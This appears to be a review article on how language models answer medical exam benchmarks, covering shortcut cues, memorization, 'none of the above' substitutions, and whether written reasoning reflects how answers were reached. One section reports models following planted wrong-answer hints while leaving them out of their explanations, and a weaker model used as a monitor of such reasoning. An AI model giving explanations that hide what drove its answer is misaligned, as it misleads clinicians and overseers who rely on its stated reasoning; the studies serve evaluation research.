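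The team also gave the models a medicine with a list of ingredients and asked whether the list matched the medicine. Half of the lists were correct, and in the other half the team had replaced half of the ingredients. Four models answered yes every time, so they scored exactly 50%. Giving one of them, a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B, the most relevant pharmacopoeia entries raised its score to 82%. The reported figures imply that it still answered yes for 39 of the 110 faulty lists.

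Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on names, but they never changed a name to see whether the answer would change. A model that has learned nothing else about a medicine can guess only from its name, and a model that answers yes to every list isn't using the name at all. The experiment is good evidence that these mostly small, older models had not learned the recipes. Asking about the same recipes under new names, or about invented medicines, would test the claim more directly.

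### Removing the evidence from BioASQ questions

Researchers can also delete whole classes of words, such as all the nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) did this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* with recent models and several sets of language tasks. One was MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs whose label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. Another consisted of 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, each with passages from the research literature that contain the evidence.

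They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a question whose answer is yes above one whose answer is no. Guessing scores 50%, and the measure does not reward a model for saying yes to everything, which most of the models increasingly did when the evidence was damaged. They then calculated what share of each model's lead over guessing remained after the deletion. For example, a model whose score fell from 95% to 86% would keep 36 of its 45 points, or 80%. The table gives the range across five models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OLMo 3.

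| What was left | Lead kept on MultiNLI | Lead kept on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the hypothesis or question | 26–51% | 64–89% |
| Text without nouns | 55–79% | 88–98% |
| Nouns and verbs only | 38–47% | 83–96% |

Keeping only nouns and verbs deletes small words such as "not" and "never", which are among the strongest cues in MultiNLI. To test whether these words mattered, the researchers collected 316 new sentence pairs that the models could not have seen. Two language models wrote the pairs, some in the style of MultiNLI and some without its known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. With nouns deleted, all eight models tested kept more of their lead on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without those cues. With only nouns and verbs left, the seven models tested kept more on the pairs without the cues. So the advantage of the MultiNLI style on these new pairs depended on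 the small words.

BioASQ shows no such pattern, but the two columns are not quite comparable. The researchers deleted words from both sentences on MultiNLI but only from the evidence on BioASQ, so any cue in the wording of a BioASQ question would have survived every deletion.

To look for cues of this kind, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a classifier on the questions alone, similar to the 2018 classifier for sentence pairs. It was right on 64.5% of the 248 questions from the three most recent competitions, slightly below the 64.9% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. They also found no sign of memorization. Without evidence, the models kept a similar share of their performance on BioASQ's factoid questions whether or not the questions were newer than the models' training data. OLMo's training text contained some of the evidence passages, but their presence made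 no detectable difference.

The researchers found no cue in the questions and no sign of memorized items, so they infer that the models most likely answered from biomedical knowledge. A model that has learned a published finding does not need the passage. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on ruling out other explanations, and a language model could pick up patterns that a count of words and word pairs would miss. The same classifier also did somewhat better than chance on the other 1,271 questions, 84% of the total, which come from older competitions.

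The model may also be recalling facts. If it remembers that a drug failed in trials, it can answer a yes/no question about that drug without any inference. Such recall is still evidence against the view that models only exploit phrasing, but a high BioASQ score is a poor measure of how well a model reads the evidence.

### A cue can be present and unused

A search can turn up many cues, most of which a model may ignore. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 7,706 medical questions with images from six sets, therefore treats a suspicious feature only as a candidate until there is evidence that it affects models' answers. A model's ability to answer with part of the question missing is stronger evidence than the feature's presence. An edit provides even stronger evidence if it removes the cue, keeps the medicine and the right answer, and changes what models choose.

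For one test, they took 302 questions that included a detail about the patient's background, such as ethnicity, occupation or drug use, that wasn't needed for the answer. They deleted the detail or made it more general. Experts checked 50 of the edits and found them all medically valid. They judged each question separately, since such details are sometimes medically relevant.

| Model family | Models | Average change in accuracy (points) | Mentions of the detail followed by a loss |
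|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | −0.02 | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | −1.29 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 5 | +0.05 | 2.9% |
| MedGemma | 3 | +0.26 | 5.8% |

Removing the details hardly changed accuracy. The MedGemma models mentioned them in their explanations about four times as often as the GPT models did. Yet the MedGemma models were slightly more accurate without the details, so a model can evidently mention a detail without depending on it.

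The last column gives the share of mentions where the model answered the original question correctly but the edited one incorrectly. Wang and colleagues treat these cases as harmful reliance. But without a baseline from rerunning the original questions, nobody can tell how many of these errors the edit caused.

Edits to the answer options had a clearer effect. In the invented potassium question, the correct option was longer than the rest. Wang and colleagues found 306 real questions with this flaw that they could safely repair. They lengthened one or two distractors without changing the correct option, and accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points across 17 models. The models chose the lengthened distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often, so the edit did not just make the questions more confusing.

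A longer distractor is usually also more specific, which could make it more medically convincing. The team therefore tried shortening the correct option instead and showing models only the options. The models then chose the correct option 6.8 points less often. Shortening can remove medical detail too, so this does not completely separate length from content. The effect of lengthening the distractors varied greatly between models. MedGemma 27B lost 9.3 points, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, with an interval that includes zero.

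MedQA-MM is a set of 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues filtered or repaired to weaken such cues. They describe it as "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free". Despite its name, its questions come from three of the six image sets, not from MedQA. Models scored 5.2% without the images and 12.3% with only the options. Guessing would give about 20%, so removing cues cannot by itself explain scores this low. The team selected questions partly for difficulty and for dependence on the image, which favours questions that models get wrong without it, and a model that declines to answer also scores zero. Even with the images, question text and options all included, the average was only 26.6%.

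## Do models follow the case when the expected answer is wrong or missing?

Besides lengthening a distractor, which leaves the right answer among the options, researchers can remove the right answer or add a fact that makes the usual answer wrong.

### Replacing the right answer with "none"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed the none-of-the-others substitution, which replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers". In the invented potassium case, it would replace spironolactone. The new option shares no wording or meaning with the vignette, so a model can't find it by association and has to rule out the other three drugs.

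The team made this change to 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from Spanish university entrance exams that had never been public. The models answered without instructions to reason step by step. On the English MMLU questions, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% for OpenAI's o3-mini, from 84% to 58% for GPT-4o, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 66% to 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions, where a drop like GPT-4o's from 84% to 58% counts as a 31% loss.

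Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger loss on the public questions as a sign of contamination, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. Comparing languages should be a better test, because each set has both an original version and a professional translation that models are less likely to have seen. They conclude that models lose more in the original language, but their average losses are slightly larger on the translations, at 58.4% versus 56.9% for MMLU and 50.2% versus 49.8% for the Spanish exams.

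Lost memory doesn't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9%. Blind guessing would score 25%, so the model must have either avoided "None of the other answers" or favored the distractors. The team suggests that models learn during training that "none of the other answers" is seldom right. Such an exam-taking habit would also mislead a model that reasons about the case but isn't sure of the answer.

Memorization can even make the edited questions easier, because a model that has memorized the text of the right answer can choose "none" when that text is missing, without any medical reasoning. The size of the drop in accuracy therefore does not prove whether a model reasons or has memorized the question.

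### Sixty-eight questions from MedQA

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step before each answer.

| Model | Original | Edited | Drop (points) |
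|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the study's table. Its text gives different drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but only the table agrees with the numbers of right answers. The team also seems to have calculated the published confidence intervals from a different set of 74 questions. A drop measured on 68 questions must be a multiple of 1/68, but every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74. For example, the interval for DeepSeek-R1 runs from 2.70% (2/74) to 18.92% (14/74).

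Bedi and colleagues report that even the two most resilient models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, declined significantly. DeepSeek-R1 had six fewer right answers on the edited questions, but whether that is significant depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which they did not publish. If six answers went from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.03. If seven went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, p = 0.07, which is not significant. The decline for o3-mini is significant whatever the unpublished counts are. It lost a net 11 answers and had missed only three of the original questions, so at most three could have improved, and even 14 losses against three gains would give p = 0.01.

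DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are also the two models in the study trained to reason at length before answering, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop in the MMLU test. This training may well help a model reject all the options it is given, but more reasoning by the same model does not always help. Warner and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models improved their scores on nearly every medical question set, but not on PubMedQA or on a test of whether a model can recognise that none of the options is right.

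The order of the other models is less stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost far more than GPT-4o on MMLU (46 points against 26) but less on MedQA (26 against 37). The prompts and subjects differed, but if the drop measured a general tendency to memorize, the models' order should not change so easily.

### What else the substitution tests

The two versions don't require quite the same clinical reasoning, though Bedi and colleagues argue that they do and that a model that truly reasons should therefore score the same on both. To answer the original potassium question, a test-taker only has to see that spironolactone fits best, but the edited version also requires knowing that amlodipine, hydrochlorothiazide and doxazosin do not fit.

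On a four-option question, a model that judged each distractor correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would reject all three about 86% of the time (0.95³). That is close to DeepSeek-R1's score. To score as low as Llama 3.3, it would have to misjudge each distractor about a quarter of the time, since 0.75³ is about 42%. The extra difficulty of rejecting every distractor can therefore explain the smallest drop without any shortcut. The largest drops imply either that the models were much worse at judging the distractors than their original scores suggested, or that they tended to avoid choosing "none".

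Some reluctance to choose "none" is sensible. If "none" is right in only 5% of the exam questions that offer it, a test-taker who knows this should choose it only when the details of the case favour it over the other options by more than 19 to 1. Doctors who have sat many exams might hesitate too, but neither team tested people on the edited questions, so we can't compare the models' drop with a human one.

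The remaining options may also be defensible. Many exam questions ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so removing the best option can make the second best correct. Of the 100 questions in the MedQA sample, 32 were left out of the test, which suggests that this happens often. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to exclude questions that already had an option such as "All of the above", but such a program would not exclude questions with a reasonable distractor. A single clinician checked the MedQA questions, and approving a proposed answer is easier than arriving at it unprompted.

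Another weakness is that "none" is the right answer to every edited question, so a model that chose it whenever it appeared would score 100%. The fix is to also offer "none" in other questions, where it replaces a wrong option and the right answer is still present. Here are invented results for two models.

| Share of questions answered "none" | Right answer removed | Right answer present |
|---|---|---|
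| Model A | 45% | 2% |
| Model B | 80% | 45% |

Model A responds more to the case than Model B does, although Model B scores far higher on the usual measure, which is how often a model answers "none" when the right answer has been removed (80% against 45%). Model B also answers "none" to nearly half of the questions that do have a right answer. Removing the right answer raises its rate of "none" by 35 points, compared with 43 for Model A.

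### Three ways to decline the same question

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models' answers depend on the wording of the option that replaces the correct one. It used questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and difficult real cases from JAMA, a medical journal. The 17 models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The replacement option was "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". With "None of the Above", the prompt told models to choose that option once they had ruled out the others, which should reduce confusion about its purpose.

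Every model did worse when the right answer was missing from the options than when it was listed. On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. All four Gemma 3 models and three of the four Qwen 2.5 models chose it less often than blind guessing would.

GPT-5.2's rate fell to 25% when the option was labeled "I don't know" and to 20% when it was labeled "I need assistance". The patients and distractors were the same in all three versions, so the difference must come from the label. A score based on one label therefore can't measure only how well the model uses the case.

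Guo and colleagues treat the three labels as serving the same function because each lets the model avoid a wrong answer, and they interpret the falling rates as a lack of humility. But the labels have different meanings. If a model has correctly ruled out every distractor, "I don't know" is a poor description of the result. A doctor should worry more that the model chose a wrong diagnosis instead.

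The team defines the "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its rate of declining when the right answer is absent. Within model families, the deficit tends to grow with model size. Part of this trend is arithmetic, because the deficit can't be larger than the accuracy. A tiny model with 30% accuracy has a deficit of at most 30 points, while a large one with 80% accuracy can have a deficit of 80.

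Asking models to reason step by step made them decline more often, by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases, but most of the gap remained. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 2 points on average. This is some evidence that models partly fail to check the options when they answer directly, and that writing out the reasoning makes them check more.

*CLEAR* also varied the number of distractors from one to three while leaving the right answer in place. Accuracy fell with each addition, which Guo and colleagues describe as models struggling to separate signal from noise. Guessing would produce much of this fall. If a model can answer some questions and guesses blindly on the rest, a second distractor cuts its chance on each guess from 1/2 to 1/3, and a third cuts it from 1/3 to 1/4. The second distractor should therefore lower accuracy by twice as many points as the third.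 On MedQA, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model lost 14 points and then 7, and the largest lost 7 and then 4, which almost exactly fits this pattern. On the JAMA cases, the largest lost 10 and then 7.1, so the third distractor lowered accuracy more than guessing can explain.

With each added distractor, the rate at which GPT-5.2 declined to answer fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy. A steep fall is expected, because each distractor is another chance for error. A model that wrongly accepted each distractor 20% of the time would decline 80% of questions with one distractor, 64% with two and 51% with three. When the right answer is present, the model can choose it instead of a distractor, which prevents some of those errors.

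### Familiar cases with a fact that rules out the usual answer

A more direct test keeps an ordinary set of options and changes the case. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 such questions. The design is based on the Einstellung effect, a finding in psychology that people keep using a learned way of solving a problem when it no longer works.

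In one question, a patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause bleeding in the brain. Medical texts often mention anticoagulants and brain bleeds together, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. GPT-4o still reasoned that one was possible, citing an abnormal recording of the brain's electrical activity. In another question, about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 proposed using a special forehead cuff that does not exist.

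Other questions involve a test result near the usual treatment threshold in a patient to whom that threshold doesn't apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, and in some of these a familiar diagnosis or treatment is plausible but not yet justified. Three physicians reviewed the questions, and a question was included only if a majority thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

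Five physicians, who had two hours for the test, averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50%, and o1 scored 48%. The physicians' lead over each model was statistically significant. Each model answered every question 15 times, with tiny changes to the patient's age. Several models specialised in medicine scored close to zero, well below the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The team attributes this to rambling answers, so these scores are probably a poor measure of whether the models understood the cases.

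The physicians' accuracy was 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, which implies about 52% on the rest, so the questions that physicians found hard were no harder for the model. This is consistent with the physicians and the model failing for different reasons, but it doesn't show why the model fails.

Kim and colleagues also use these 20 questions to argue that the answer key is sound. They expect flawed questions to produce inconsistent answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. Ambiguous questions might produce inconsistent answers, but a wrong key would make a capable model look consistently wrong. The team's manual check is better evidence, because it found no systematic flaws in the eight questions that both the model and the physicians missed.

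A model that diagnoses a bleed in a patient without a brain has failed to use a decisive fact in the case, and an unfamiliar answer format can't explain that error. The overall score is harder to interpret because it includes the questions about seeking more information. A model that always commits to an answer would fail many of those even if it had understood the case, much as GPT-5.2 avoided "I need assistance". The test also has no matched questions in which the same patient has a brain, so we can't tell from the score how many errors the familiar cue caused. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect.

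They also wrote the questions to exploit weaknesses they expected language models to have, and they acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to see such cases. The 52% score therefore doesn't estimate how well a model would perform on ordinary patients.

Warner and colleagues later included the test in *Medmarks* as M-ARC. Models averaged 36.8% on it, compared with 78% on MedQA. The 36.8% average covers models from tiny open ones to GPT-5.2, so it does not show how far the best models have moved beyond 52%.

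Grok 4 was especially sensitive to the order of the options on these questions. Its highest and lowest scores differed by 11 points over three runs in which the order varied, but by only 2 points when the order was fixed. The difference shrank less for GPT-5.1 (from 5 points to 3) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 5 to 2). Some of Grok 4's answers to these unusual cases therefore depended on an option's position in the list, which has nothing to do with the patient.

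### Four changes to Polish medical exams

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, changed the answer format on a much larger scale. Their collection has 38,431 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, some in both Polish and English. They could alter 68% of the questions in one of four ways.

The first change applies to questions that list several numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1, 3 and 4". It removes the combinations, so the model must name every true statement and no false one. The second removes options such as "answers C and D are correct", so the model must mark all the right answers itself. The third replaces the right answer with a statement that none of the answers is correct. The fourth removes all the options.

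The best of the 21 models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, scored 28.4 points lower on the altered English questions than on the originals, and 31 points lower in Polish. Lasik and colleagues found little evidence of contamination and concluded that ordinary multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

Much of a drop this size could come from stricter marking, as with the all-or-nothing grading of differential diagnoses described earlier. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time. In the original format, it could often find the right combination after judging two or three statements, as a well-prepared student would, because one false statement may rule out several options. The altered version tests knowledge more thoroughly, but a lower score on it is not evidence that the model ignored the question in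 the original format.

The none-of-the-answers group has a weakness in how its questions were selected. When a question suited both this substitution and removing the options, the team removed the options, so the questions left for the substitution were mostly ones that make no sense without a list to choose from. Many of these probably ask for the best of the available options, and the second best may become defensible once the best is gone. A program selected the questions by their wording, without the clinical check that excluded about a third of the MedQA sample.

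Questions without options need a judge because a right answer can take many forms. The team used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and compared its verdicts with those of medical experts on 743 answers. The model was somewhat more lenient, accepting 270 answers to the experts' 220, so its grading probably didn't cause the drop. The reported agreement (0.65 on a scale corrected for chance) implies that the model and the experts gave the same verdict on about 84% of the answers. But the experts had rejected the question as unclear or invalid in 167 of 1,200 cases (14%), so some models may have lost points on questions that no longer had one right answer.

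While preparing the test, the team noticed that several models seemed to favour the letter used in a sample answer, which an earlier version of the instructions included to show the format. The order in which the instructions listed the letters may also have influenced the models. A sample letter contains no information about the patient, so a model whose answer depends on it is clearly failing to follow the case. The team removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the models' output to valid answers.

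### The same knowledge in different formats

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) compared three answer formats on questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, MedXpertQA and the health part of a harder version of MMLU. Models chose an option, wrote a short answer, or wrote a ranked list of possible answers. A language model judged the written answers, and a list counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it. The last two rows show versions of Qwen2.5 7B that the team trained on a single format.

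| Model | Choosing an option | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.7% | 49.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.7% | 47.0% | 61.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.0% | 47.6% | 50.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 17.8% | 3.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to choose options | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to write lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

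The model in the last row was marked correct on almost half of its lists but only about 1% of its short answers. It kept writing lists when the instructions asked for something else, and the grading program couldn't extract an answer from them. HuatuoGPT-o1 also often ignored the required format. Because these low scores result from formatting failures, they can't show whether the models used the question.

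Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini scored about 8 to 10 points lower on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice questions, which Taveekitworachai and colleagues interpret as reliance on cues in the format. In the study of diagnosis prompts described earlier, hiding the options lowered a similar model's MedQA score by 22 points. But options also help a test-taker who reasons, by showing which distinctions matter and how specific the answer should be. The comparison is also uneven, because the written formats include only questions that a language model classified as suitable for conversion.

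Most models did better with lists than with short answers, and the team concludes that models often have the right answer available but fail to select it. A list also gives a model more chances, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists had 3.4 items on average. The right answer appeared in 68.5% of its lists, and its ranking score was 58.9% on the scale BioASQ uses for factoid questions. Together, these figures imply that the right answer came first in between 49% and 59% of cases. At the lower end, the first item would be no more accurate than the short answer, and the list's whole advantage would come from the extra guesses.

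Testers can avoid some of these problems by grading an answer's content separately from its layout. Warner and colleagues found that even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a brief answer, and that simple grading programs marked correct choices as wrong. Their own program accepts the letter, the text of the option or both, and is meant to recognise phrases such as "not C". It still marks an answer wrong if the model gives the right text with the wrong letter.

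## Can a model's written reasoning or its internals show how it answered?

A model can give a sound explanation for an answer it reached some other way. In the invented potassium case, a model might choose spironolactone and explain that the drug blocks aldosterone, so the body retains potassium. The explanation is medically sound, but the model could still have picked option C because it was the longest. Its training text included many passages linking spironolactone with potassium, so it can write a good argument for that option however it chose it. In the tests with missing images, some right answers came with descriptions of pictures the models had never received.

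Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Whether an explanation is faithful doesn't depend on whether it is medically correct. One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Another way is to edit the written reasoning, or cut it short and have the model continue from there. If the argument about aldosterone led to the answer, replacing it with an argument for hydrochlorothiazide should usually change the answer. If the model still answers C, the argument probably had little effect on its answer.

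### Misleading hints in medical questions

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used both methods. They added one sentence after the answer options in 8,627 questions from MedMisBench, a set that pairs medical questions with misleading statements. The sentence was either an evidence cue or an answer cue. An evidence cue was a false medical claim supporting a particular wrong option, such as a false statement about which bile ducts drain part of the liver. An answer cue only named the same wrong option, as in "The correct answer is D."

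They tested GPT-5.4, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and R1-14B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The two open models show their full reasoning, while GPT-5.4 shows only its final response. The last two columns of the table come from a subset of 1,153 questions, for which another model checked whether each response mentioned the cue.

| Model | Chose the wrong option, no cue | With evidence cue | With answer cue | Response omits evidence cue | Response omits answer cue |
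|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% | 52% | 87% |

Random variation explains little of this. On 444 questions that R1-14B had first answered correctly, it chose the cued wrong option 5.2% of the time when rerun without a cue, 69.4% with the evidence cue, and 86.0% with the answer cue.

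GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option in 61% of the responses that did not mention the answer cue. So in about 53% of all its responses to that cue (0.87 × 0.61), it gave the suggested wrong answer and left the suggestion out of its explanation. Responses that did not mention the evidence cue were usually unaffected by it, and GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option in only 2% of such responses. When an explanation leaves out a cue, the model may therefore have either ignored the cue or followed it.

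The cue appeared more often in the full reasoning. The two open models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of their reasoning traces, the text they write before the final response. In earlier tests with general questions, reasoning models often mentioned the cue less than 20% of the time, so results from one kind of cue may not apply to another.

Following the answer cue was not always unreasonable, because a bare statement of the correct answer looks like an answer key. The cue's effect on GPT-5.4 also depended on its source. It raised the model's choice of the named option by 71 points when attributed to an authority such as a guideline, by 53 when given no source, and by only 4 when attributed to the patient. Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation that doesn't mention a hint is always unfaithful. A hint might draw a model's attention to option D, and the model might then find arguments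 for D that really do lead it to choose that option.

To see how an unmentioned cue affects the reasoning, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B reached the suggested answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at every fourth sentence. For each cut, they gave the model the same question without the cue, followed by the trace up to that point, and had it continue the reasoning from there 30 times. Since the cue was gone, any remaining bias towards the suggested answer had to come from the reasoning already written.

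The probability of the suggested answer typically reached 50% about 35% of the way through the trace with evidence cues, and 72% of the way through with answer cues. The written reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, even though it didn't mention the cue that had slanted it. The late rise with answer cues could mean that most of the reasoning mattered little, but models may also commit late in ordinary traces, which the study didn't include for comparison. The 40 traces also came from one small model and from questions on which the cue had a clear effect.

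Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, try to spot the misled answers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 78% of them from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% from any model's final response. Without a description of warning signs that the researchers had drawn up from the same data, it caught 46% from the reasoning rather than 78%.

These tests work because the researchers know which hint they planted. In an ordinary exam question, a model may use a cue that nobody planted, such as an option's length or a stock phrase, so a reader doesn't know what the explanation should mention. Occasionally a model describes a shortcut. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, quote OpenAI's o3-mini on a question about a patient who lacks the antibody IgA. The right answer depends on a link between IgA deficiency,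 coeliac disease and poor absorption of vitamins. The model chose another option, and its stated reason was that this was "the only option referring to antibodies". This is fairly good evidence of a shortcut, since the stated reason concerns the wording of the options rather than the patient, but it is a single wrong answer.

### Does asking for reasoning change the answer?

If a model's written reasoning affects its answers, asking for that reasoning should change some of them, and ideally improve them. Asking for it made almost no difference to InstructGPT's scores in 2022, and it lowered scores in a newer study. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) gave 4,183 MedMCQA questions to MedGemma 4B, which scored 47.6% when it answered directly and 41.9% when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step prompting changed 750 answers from right to wrong and 512 from wrong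 to right, a difference far too large to be chance.

The loss may reflect the scoring more than the reasoning. The study limited each output to 256 tokens, and its program took the first valid letter as the answer. In one example, a baby has white patches in the mouth that rub off, which is typical of candidiasis, a yeast infection. The output began by describing option A, tuberculosis, as unlikely and stopped during the discussion of option B. The program recorded A as the answer.

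Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that scoring errors cannot explain the loss because the scoring program failed to find an answer in only 2.1% of step-by-step outputs. But that figure excludes outputs where the program found a letter the model had not chosen.

They also checked which of the four answer letters MedGemma gave the highest probability before it wrote anything. That letter was correct 51.8% of the time, more often than the answers from either prompt. MedGemma could evidently reach many right answers without writing any reasoning, so even a perfect explanation of one of those answers would be weak evidence of how it got there. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which further weakens written explanations as evidence.

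*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) compared 77 models on three tests, each meant to measure one part of medical reasoning. The test of reasoning processes used 862 hard questions from existing sets, including MedQA. The test of cognitive biases used mARC-QA, the questions in which one fact rules out the usual answer. The test of metacognition, the ability to recognise the limits of one's knowledge, used MedQA questions with extra options such as "I don't know or cannot answer". The options had no letters, so models had to write out the answer.

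| | Hard MedQA questions | Cognitive biases | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.0% | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3% | 41.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 34% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 78% | 52% |
| o3 | 78% | 68% | 64% |

Merenda and colleagues conclude that even the best models have significant limits in complex medical reasoning. But the hard questions were ones that fewer than half of the systems in an earlier study had answered correctly, so low scores were likely. On the test of cognitive biases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both scored above the physicians' 66% in the original study, although the answer format differed.

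The team also sorted 150 questions by the type of reasoning they required and found that models did worst on those requiring induction, which means inferring a general rule from observations. But all 50 induction questions came from PubMedQA, so the difficulty could come from that question set. The labels also describe only the reasoning a question requires, so they don't show how a model answered it.

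Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects here too. On the hard MedQA questions, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 16.3% to 27.7% but lowered MedGemma 27B's from 32.7% to 11.7%. MedGemma scored 39.7% when the prompt included worked examples, so it probably had trouble with the answer format rather than the medicine.

In one case, a young man's lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before and has no rash, which suggests hereditary angioedema, an inherited disorder. Llama 3.3 chose epinephrine, the usual treatment for a severe allergic reaction. Its explanation mentioned the disorder and the right treatment, plasma, but described plasma as not being a first-line emergency treatment. Scoring only the final answer would not show that the model had the relevant association and still gave the familiar answer.

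### Grading the steps

MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions, gives credit for individual steps. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, describe how medical experts wrote out the steps needed to answer each question. An explanation's score is

steps present in the model's explanation / steps needed to reach the answer.

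In the potassium case, the steps might be that potassium is high, that lisinopril already lowers aldosterone, and that spironolactone blocks the remaining aldosterone. An explanation that left out the lisinopril step would score two-thirds.

A language model's unaided grading of explanations is a poor substitute for an expert's. Experts graded the explanations of twelve models, and GPT-4o mini graded them again. When GPT-4o mini had the experts' steps, its scores correlated well with the experts' grades (0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model). When it had to work out the necessary steps itself, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and its average score for every model was at least 0.82, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 from the experts.

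MedGemma 27B got the experts' highest grade for reasoning, 0.759, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning grade. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can reach a wrong answer through partly valid reasoning, or a right one through flawed reasoning. The grade also rewards completeness without directly penalizing extra false steps, and o3 does not show its full reasoning. Some of MedGemma's wrong answers may again be formatting failures, since a program extracted its answers from step-by-step text.

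The team estimated that about 25% of the questions were in MedGemma's training data. On 200 questions without signs of contamination, its accuracy was notably lower, but the grade for its reasoning hardly changed. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, this suggests that memorization had helped it choose answers without improving its explanations.

*MedPRMBench* tests whether a model can find the faulty steps in an argument. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with sound explanations for 6,500 questions and had language models insert 14 types of error, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check. A team of 86 physicians reviewed the material. When two physicians independently labelled the steps in a sample, they agreed on 84.7% of them.

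One altered explanation contains a made-up tumour marker result that later steps rely on. It still ends with the right diagnosis, immature teratoma (a type of ovarian tumour), so it would get full marks on an ordinary exam that grades only the final answer.

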